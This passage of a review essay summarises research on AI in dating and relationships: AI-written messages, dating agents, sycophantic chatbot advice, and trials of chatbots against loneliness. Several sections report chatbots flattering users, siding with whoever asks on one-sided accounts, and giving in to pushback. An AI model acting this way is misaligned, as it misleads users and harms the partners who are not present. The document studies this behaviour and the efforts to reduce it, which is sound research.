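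*From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It is based on interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese. Most took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One participant, given the pseudonym Kelly, almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her: "My mom was working so hard to get closer to me". A minority disagreed, including one woman who felt that people who used AI this way were taking a shortcut in getting to know her.

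Kelly was touched and the wife with the greeting cards was furious, probably because AI gave a different kind of help in each case. All of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had themselves used AI for help with relationships, which might have made them more lenient, but the Michigan experiment suggests that a recipient's own use matters little. The interviewees mostly wanted AI to analyse a situation and suggest an approach, and they disliked sending its wording to people they were close to. Spending an evening asking a chatbot how to reach her daughter is still evidence that a mother cares, because an indifferent mother would be unlikely to do it, whereas an indifferent husband can easily have ChatGPT fill in a Valentine's card.

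Dating platforms have a harder choice, because they can't see which kind of help a user had. Ante argues that bans are difficult to enforce and would punish anxious users and people writing in a foreign language. He favours optional, verifiable disclosure. That seems fairer than a ban, but few senders have a reason to disclose their use of AI if it would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Agents that talk for the user

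Some companies want to go further and let software hold the conversation. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, has imagined AI "dating concierges" that would date each other to identify compatible users, and Grindr hopes to have an AI wingman running by 2027, PsyPost reports. These tools appeal to people because online dating takes effort. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, calls it a form of labor in *Can AI improve your dating life?* (Hindi, 2026).

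An agent that messages matches on its owner's behalf needs matches who are willing to talk to it. For *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love in November and December 2025. Respondents saw mock-ups of such an agent and said how they would feel if it talked with a potential partner while they were away, and if somebody else's agent answered them. The approximate shares below are derived from the averages in the researchers' statistical model.

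| Answer | Own agent talks to a match | Someone else's agent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 12% |
| Maybe | 24% | 28% |
| No | 38% | 60% |

Comparing each person's two answers shows the same pattern. About 41% were more willing to send an agent than to meet one, and only 2% were less willing. In a distinct group of roughly a quarter of users, 98% would or might send an agent, but only 10% would fully engage with one that contacted them.

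The model behind these figures places willingness (θ) on a scale where 0 is the average user and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For each question, it estimates the chance of answering at least "maybe":

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the level of willingness at which a user has a 50% chance of answering at least "maybe", and a is how sharply that chance rises around that point. For sending an agent, b is −0.38 and a is 4.20, so an average user's chance is 83%. For talking to someone else's agent, b is 0.32 and a is 2.82, so the chance is 29%.

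A market built on these preferences would produce many unwanted messages. If the app paired users at random, the chance that one would send an agent and the other would engage with it is about 0.38 × 0.12, or between 4% and 5%. Counting each "maybe" as half a yes raises it to 13%. Women were less willing than men both to send an agent and to engage with one. Counting only a definite yes, women would engage with about 8% of contacts from men's agents, and men with about 13% of those from women's. Allowing only people willing to talk to agents to send one would exclude about two-thirds of would-be senders. Directing agents to the most receptive tenth of users would work better, because those users would engage with 65% of contacts.

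The people most enthusiastic about agents were those whose matches rarely turned into conversations and who felt bad about it. Like the caring people in the illustration who can't write a good message, they have the most to gain from help, but they may also be the easiest to sell it to.

People are probably more willing to send an AI agent than to receive one, but the survey may exaggerate the gap. In *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026), the question about sending an agent offered one way to refuse, while the question about receiving one offered two, including "That's weird, I only want to chat with a real person". About 91% of respondents answered in Russian, all were volunteers from one app, and two of the authors work for the platform. None of the respondents had met an actual agent, and people may behave differently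 once one writes to them.

The same platform's users were much more favorable toward AI that doesn't take part in their conversations. In a separate survey of 2,894 people in spring 2026, about 80% of those who gave a rating were interested in an AI description of how they and a match would get on as a couple, and 79% in an AI summary of their personality tests. Fewer, 62%, were interested in tips on what to write.

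### Do the relationships last?

None of these studies followed couples over time, so they can't show whether AI-written messages lead to better or worse relationships. The experiments measure readers' impressions of a single message or a short exchange, and Ante's interviews cover dating only up to about the first date.

Wan and Hwang come closest to answering this question, but they rely on what users told them and did not interview anyone's partner. About half of their interviewees thought AI had done little or nothing for their relationships, though most of those wanted to keep using it, often because it calmed them down. The other half thought it had helped. Jimmy, a 27-year-old automotive technician, says he would not have a girlfriend without AI, because he used to miss hints and kept asking it what to do next. The people who felt helped also tended to use AI less over time, and some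 said they had learned to manage without it.

Researchers could run a better test for dating by randomly assigning app users to write with or without AI, then counting replies, first dates, second dates and couples still together a year later. Second dates would be especially informative, because by then both people have heard each other talk without help.

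## How good is AI relationship advice, and what does it do to conflicts?

Many people who ask AI about their relationships mainly want it to work out what is going on, as most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees did. Users rate the advice highly, but chatbots take the user's side much more often than human advisers do. In experiments, people whose chatbot approved of their conduct in a quarrel were less willing to apologise than people whose chatbot condemned it. Researchers don't yet know how much of that difference comes from the approval and how much from the condemnation.

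### What people ask

For *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) recruited 25 people who use AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships, collected 90 of their prompts and interviewed 17 people. According to a summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the users gave AI several roles, including interpreter, therapist and executive. Ruth used her chatbot as an interpreter when she pasted in Tom's message and asked whether he was still angry. The participants also had to deal with flattery and the risk of over-relying on AI, and they developed their own prompting tactics to get around its limits. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is.

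For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Relationships accounted for 12% of these, or about 4,500 conversations, behind health (27%) and careers (26%). One person, for example, asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy.

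### One side of the story

The chatbot usually has only the user's account. Ruth asked whether it was reasonable of Tom to walk out over a credit card bill. Tom might have asked whether it was reasonable to leave before he said something he would regret. A fair-minded adviser could say no to Ruth and yes to Tom, because each question leaves out facts that would change the answer.

An honest friend who heard only Ruth's account could make the same mistake. A sycophantic adviser makes a different one by favouring whoever is asking, even when it has all the facts. Better training can reduce this bias, but the adviser would still not have heard Tom's account.

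The magazine Dazed describes a couple who both consulted ChatGPT. Lauren looked through her boyfriend's phone and found that ChatGPT had told him she was "a distraction" from his mission. ChatGPT was also encouraging her to break up with him. After they split up, they considered trying again. Lauren wanted him to understand her, but he sent her ten discussion points that ChatGPT had drawn up from his side of the story.

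Lauren's story is a single case, but researchers can test for the same pattern by asking a model about a conflict from each side separately. They call it moral sycophancy when the model clears whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother, who had gone out for drinks without making dinner. A morally sycophantic model tells the user they did nothing wrong, and tells the mother the same if she asks. Sometimes nobody is at fault, but a model that routinely clears both sides is giving inconsistent judgments.

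A model can avoid some of this bias if it doesn't know which party is the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 60 disputes over things like overhanging trees, loans and child custody. The researchers wrote each dispute from both parties' points of view, using the same facts, and varied which party was "me" and whose story came first. They let two models consult a copy of themselves that did not know which side the user was on, and both models mostly adopted the copy's verdict. A user could try something similar by describing a quarrel between "A" and "B", but the models in this test had both parties' accounts, and the user can only guess at the other person's.

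Hearing only one side matters most where there is abuse. A controlling man may describe his girlfriend's evenings with friends as disloyalty and ask how to make her see it. A woman whose partner frightens her may say that she overreacted and ask for help with a better apology. A chatbot that accepts either description makes things worse. Training chatbots to challenge every user wouldn't solve this, because the woman already blames herself. Training them to suspect the absent partner wouldn't solve it either, since one of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is agreeing, on a one-sided account, that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Tseng and Liang list abuse among the harms that AI advice might worsen. Experiments can provide little evidence about this, partly because researchers avoid distressing volunteers with serious conflicts.

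### How often do chatbots side with the user?

The best-known measurements come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. For the requests and the statements, they calculated how often a model approved of what the user had done or planned to do:

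endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the replies. The formula leaves out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority. For the median model, it counted only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice. In the preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers reported the same pattern when they counted the replies without a clear position in various ways.

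Human advisers, who were Reddit users and professional columnists, responded with approval to 39% of the requests for advice. The paper reports the models' average as 48% higher and uses 49% as its headline figure. These figures seem to be percentage points, because the researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from the human 39%. If so, the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as the humans. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes AI as "49 percent more likely" to affirm a user's view, which would understate the difference.

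For the Reddit posts, models only had to say whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, so the human approval rate was 0% by design. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because answering at random would have cleared about 50%. To show bias towards the user, researchers also need to know how often models blame people the community cleared, or how they respond to both sides of the same conflict. For the harmful actions, which included forging a former supervisor's signature, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%.

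Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, and that humans are also likely to flatter (quoted in Simanaitis Says, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). In their published response, Cheng and colleagues say they chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because people often expect AI to be neutral, and that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They leave open whether close friends would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

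The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. All the tests took place between March and August 2025, and the models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A newer experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses both problems. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Maier and colleagues classified the chats using instructions from Cheng's study and found that GPT-5.5 explicitly or implicitly affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. GPT-5.5 and the human advisers each openly challenged the plan in 3% of conversations or fewer.

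People do affirm each other fairly often, as Meng suspected, but a recent model does it far more. The human advisers were strangers, however, and averaged 65 words per conversation, compared with the model's 525. Ruth's sister, who has to see Tom at Christmas, might be more tactful than a stranger, or much blunter.

In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 prompts about romantic problems such as jealousy and fear of commitment, and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" Both models were more likely to accept the user's premises and moral position in the second answer, though the increase for moral position was much smaller in Gemini than in GPT-5 Mini. Wording a prompt as a question, a statement or a command made no consistent difference, but implying that the user was right had more influence. The size of these effects is uncertain,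 because the AI judges often disagreed with human raters about whether a model had accepted the user's premises.

### Flattery in real conversations

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude, using an automated classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. That works out to about a third of all the sycophantic conversations, and a rate of about 7% across the other topics. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%, but far fewer people asked about it.

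The 25% is not comparable with the 87% in the experiments, because endorsement rates include approval that the user deserved, while Anthropic looked for excessive agreement. In some cases Claude agreed outright that the other person was wrong. In others, it helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback from users. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and sycophancy was twice as common in conversations with pushback (18%) as in those without it (9%). But if those two rates applied to every topic, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy in relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point, so most of the gap must have another cause. One-sided accounts are a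 plausible one, because someone asking about a career move, for example, is less likely to be describing a person they are in conflict with.

The company then tried to train Claude out of this behaviour. It wrote artificial relationship conversations in which users pushed back in the ways that had led Claude to give in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the principles Anthropic has written for Claude.

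Anthropic tested the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, on real conversations that users had shared as feedback and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue them as if it had given the earlier replies itself. It was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics.

This is encouraging, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models. The test may favour newer models, since the company picked conversations that older ones had handled badly. Anthropic also checked its own product with its own classifier.

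### What approval does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute adapted from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. The table compares participants who received approval with those who received disapproval.

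| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, probably because people already had opinions about them. In these conflicts, approval raised participants' ratings of how right they were by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

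Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from AI changed these judgments. Believing that the adviser was objective strengthened the effects of approval. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Fewer than 10% of its replies encouraged them to think about the other person's point of view.

These results may not show that flattery makes people less willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been, because the live chat had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They left out a neutral version partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The flattering chatbot was realistic, since it approved about as often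 as leading commercial models do. But few people use a chatbot that condemns whatever they did, and this one may have made its users more apologetic than usual.

### The comparison with a neutral chatbot

A later project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o answered normally, and a second step removed any validating language. In an additional study, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict with either this chatbot or a sycophantic version. Afterward, those who had used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

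This seems to contradict the earlier results, even though Cheng and Lee worked on both projects. One explanation is that most of the difference in Cheng's experiments came from the chatbot that disapproved. Its users became more willing to apologise, while users of the flattering chatbot remained about as willing as before.

The studies also measured different things. Ruth can become more certain that she was right to raise the credit card bill without thinking any worse of Tom. If people take neutral replies as approval, the two chatbots in the newer study may also have been too alike to produce different results.

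The first explanation seems the most likely, but only a larger experiment could confirm it. Researchers would need to assign people to an approving, neutral or critical chatbot, or to none, and ask them the same questions before and after. If the explanation is right, the main harm from a flattering chatbot is that people don't make an apology a franker adviser might have prompted. Making chatbots neutral would then do little for the other person in the quarrel.

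### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues focused more on how repeated flattery affects people's other relationships. In their main trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

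People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, also on a 7-point scale.

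Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised people's standards for feeling understood. In the neutral group, participants felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots, not to levels of feeling understood.

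One of the shorter studies offers some support. After a single conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, 592 participants imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger when participants imagined talking to a friend or relative than when they imagined talking to a romantic partner.

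The drop in satisfaction was small (d = 0.20), and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure, so it needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. Participants also discussed topics chosen to make flattery risky. On the other hand, the chatbot, unlike many commercial products, kept no memory of the user between conversations.

### Is the advice any good?

A good adviser can be kind to someone while disagreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user whose landlord ignored black mould for six months and whose daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to destroy the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. A sycophantic reply sympathises and says that posting reviews across platforms is just sharing what happened. A better reply also sympathises but points out that reviews from multiple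 accounts are fake, and suggests one honest, documented review and a complaint to the housing authorities.

Newer models sometimes manage this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth when the person with the possibly clingy texts argued with it. Opus 4.7 answered that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This answer is useful because it answers the question and addresses what seems to be the real problem.

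In the donation experiment, participants rated GPT-5.5 as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than human advisers. It also gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often. But donations did not differ significantly. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to neither.

The model's recommendations may explain this. When asked directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated the user's perspective. That is worrying for someone who wants an independent opinion on a partner, though donating to strangers is very different from quarrelling at home.

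Other studies suggest that people act on personal advice from AI. Akbulut and colleagues cite one in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another study they cite, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. Akbulut and colleagues also had 992 people discuss relationship topics, such as setting boundaries, with a chatbot on five consecutive days. In a pilot, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers had to instruct it not to.

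No experiment described here followed a couple to see whether advice settled their argument, or included the views of the partner who never consulted the chatbot.

### Why developers have a reason to keep flattery

People like being told they are right. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat those who got approval were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

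Training can pass these preferences on to a model. Developers collect judgments about which of two replies is better, and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. If raters choose the flattering reply even 55 times in 100, training pushes the model towards flattery. Choi and colleagues report that earlier research found human raters often prefer a sycophantic answer to a truthful correction.

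A company can train its chatbot for other goals, but it risks making the product less popular. Meng adds that reducing sycophancy may make a chatbot seem less empathetic, and people use chatbots partly because they seem empathetic. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve the problem. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality won't either, if Ibrahim's participants are typical.

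The incentive to flatter has limits. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 after complaints that it was too sycophantic, and Anthropic worked to reduce flattery and publicised the result. Users who notice the flattery, as many did in the Elon survey, can complain or switch to another product.

Users notice obvious flattery more easily than a biased judgment of someone else. If Ruth asks a chatbot about a conflict with Tom and it says he overreacted, she may find the answer fair and rate it well. Tom has the most reason to object, but he isn't the customer and may never learn that she asked.

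## Does talking to a chatbot help in the short term?

Talking to a friendly chatbot for fifteen minutes makes many people feel a little less lonely straight afterwards. In experiments lasting two to four weeks, this relief mostly did not lead to a lasting drop in loneliness. Chatbots designed to treat a specific problem have had better results, though studies usually compared them with no help at all.

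Some of the early optimism came from users' own reports. In 2024, Maples and colleagues published a survey of students who used Replika when it ran on GPT-3, a language model now long out of date. The students were lonelier than average and felt well supported by the app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that 3% of users said Replika had helped prevent their suicide.

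Those reports matter, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what the app itself did. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) give selection bias as another reason such surveys can't show this, and they ran experiments instead.

### Fifteen minutes

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues paid online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another worker, using YouTube or doing nothing. They told another group that the chatbot was a person, and analysed only the 37% who believed it. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

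| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot's apparent benefit depends on the comparison. People who did nothing became lonelier, so the chatbot beat doing nothing by 11.7 points. It beat YouTube by 3.7 points and did no better than talking to a stranger.

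By the usual standard, the drops after talking to the chatbot and to a person were both small (d = 0.25 and 0.24, here comparing the same people before and after). The groups were too small to establish that the two work equally well. De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of one confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they included those people. The human partners were strangers, so the experiment can't show how a chatbot compares with a friend.

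A later experiment with 1,381 people gives better evidence about why the chatbot helped. Each participant talked to one of three chatbots, which ran on the same OpenAI model with different instructions. A caring companion called Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1 (d = 0.38 for the difference). A third chatbot, which would only help with grammar, unit conversion and arithmetic, did not significantly change loneliness.

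People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the restricted chatbot. Feeling heard statistically explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's perceived competence did. This doesn't prove that feeling heard caused the relief, but the chatbots used the same underlying model, so the experiment shows that their instructions matter.

Asking people about loneliness just before a chat might lead them to report an improvement afterwards, so De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked only at the end. Jessie's users again reported less loneliness than users of the restricted chatbot (25.6 versus 36.9, d = 0.40). However, the restricted chatbot would discuss only grammar and sums, which makes it a weak comparison, and it may even have annoyed people.

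### A week of daily chats

The same team also asked people to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Jessie ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that.

A comparison group of 362 people answered the loneliness questions once a day but did not chat with Jessie. They were lonelier than Jessie's users were after chatting, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. But this comparison favours the chatbot, because its users gave their ratings immediately after a pleasant conversation.

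Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and at least as fast among the people who never talked to Jessie. This suggests that the relief did not build up. In a later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, looked for a longer-lasting effect in 296 first-term university students, a group at risk of loneliness. For two weeks, each student texted a chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day. The researchers instructed Sam to listen actively, validate feelings and show care.

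404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among both those who texted a chatbot called Sam and those who kept a diary. Students felt less negative after texting Sam than after writing in the diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), an account from the researchers' university. After two weeks, however, those who texted Sam were still about as lonely as the diary writers.

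The human partners had some advantages over Sam. Petrova (2026) explains in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group, and that a third of those in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. An experiment should count these benefits of talking to people. The students had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which is harder to defend as part of a fair comparison. De Freitas raises the same objection, and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

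The choice of students and chatbot also limits how widely the result applies. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so a chatbot had little loneliness to relieve. They also had many potential friends nearby, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model even then, though its messages already contained more empathy than the students' did.

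### Three weeks with Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing New York Times word games. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life.

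The result makes a large effect on loneliness unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. With about 77 people in each group, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.45 but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of d = 0.2.

Users' own impressions were more positive. People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with friends and family, and by the last day the correlation was strong (0.71). But their scores for social health weren't significantly related to how humanlike they found Replika. Users may have noticed benefits that the questionnaire missed, or credited Replika with benefits it didn't provide. The same doubt applies to surveys in which users say whether a chatbot has helped them.

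Replika did not seem to satisfy the wish for company either. On days 7 and 14, though not on day 21, its users reported a stronger desire for someone to talk to than the word-game players did. Those who had most wanted company at the start were the most likely to see the chatbot as humanlike.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a much larger trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the person's choice).

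The assigned conditions made little difference to loneliness. People who used the voices ended slightly less lonely than those who typed (β = −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one), and people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (β = 0.03). Fang and colleagues adjusted these differences for time spent chatting, which the conditions themselves affected because people talked longer to the voices, so the differences don't reflect random assignment alone.

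Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the chatbot, holidays or the season caused either change, because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier (β = 0.03), socialised less with people (β = −0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (β = 0.10), even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores.

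Those people chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment. Loneliness may have led to the long chats as easily as the long chats led to loneliness. To find out which caused which, researchers would have to assign some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for half an hour.

Personal conversations with AI changed whom people wanted to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' preferences at the start and end of the same trial. Among people randomly assigned to a month of personal conversations, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human dropped by 10.3%, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among people who discussed non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues caution that stated preferences may not match what people do, but the shift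 followed only five minutes of conversation a day.

### Does a warmer chatbot do more good?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects its users. The researchers adjusted the warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour by a chosen amount. One setting made the model talk in a personal way and encourage users to bond with it, and the opposite setting made it formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

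Warm versions put people in a better mood than cold ones, by about 2.5 points on average, but this difference shrank as the sessions went on. After the month, the warm and cold groups did not differ discernibly in emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connectedness combined). The estimated differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, respectively. Unlike the Replika experiment, this one was large enough to make even a modest effect of warmth on either measure unlikely.

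The short experiments may also test warm chatbots when they are most appealing. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics. After a month, those who had discussed emotional matters were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). This does not seem to mean that confiding in a chatbot does harm, because people who discussed emotional matters every weekday ended the month much like a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Those who discussed politics ended it slightly better off than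 that group.

This last comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. If it holds, talking about feelings neither helped nor harmed people over the month. Political conversations may have been more useful because they gave people something new to think about.

Flattery doesn't seem to change this pattern. In the three-week trial described earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. They also came to feel more understood by the sycophantic chatbot, but no more understood by other people.

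### What happens when people stop?

Most of these experiments gave people a chatbot and told them to use it. Someone who already uses one every day faces a different choice, which is whether to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stopping by blocking 625 American ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

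Two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely than one day without it (β = −0.10). The difference remained two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again (β = −0.16). The two-week group also saw more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly. Their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably improve.

The result supports social displacement, the hypothesis that a technology takes time and attention away from contact with people. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. These exchanges are minor, but people have fewer reasons to contact each other when they ask ChatGPT instead.

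An effect this small should be interpreted with caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who stopped for two weeks received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although adjusting for this gave similar estimates. Because few conversations were personal, the trial can't show what happens to people who give up a chatbot they rely on for comfort.

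Which experiments apply to Ruth depends on what she would do without the chatbot. At midnight her sister is asleep, so Ruth might otherwise lie awake, and the 15-minute experiments suggest that a kind conversation with a program would be better than that. If she opens the app at six the next evening instead of calling her sister, the student experiment is the better guide.

### Why feeling heard may not be enough

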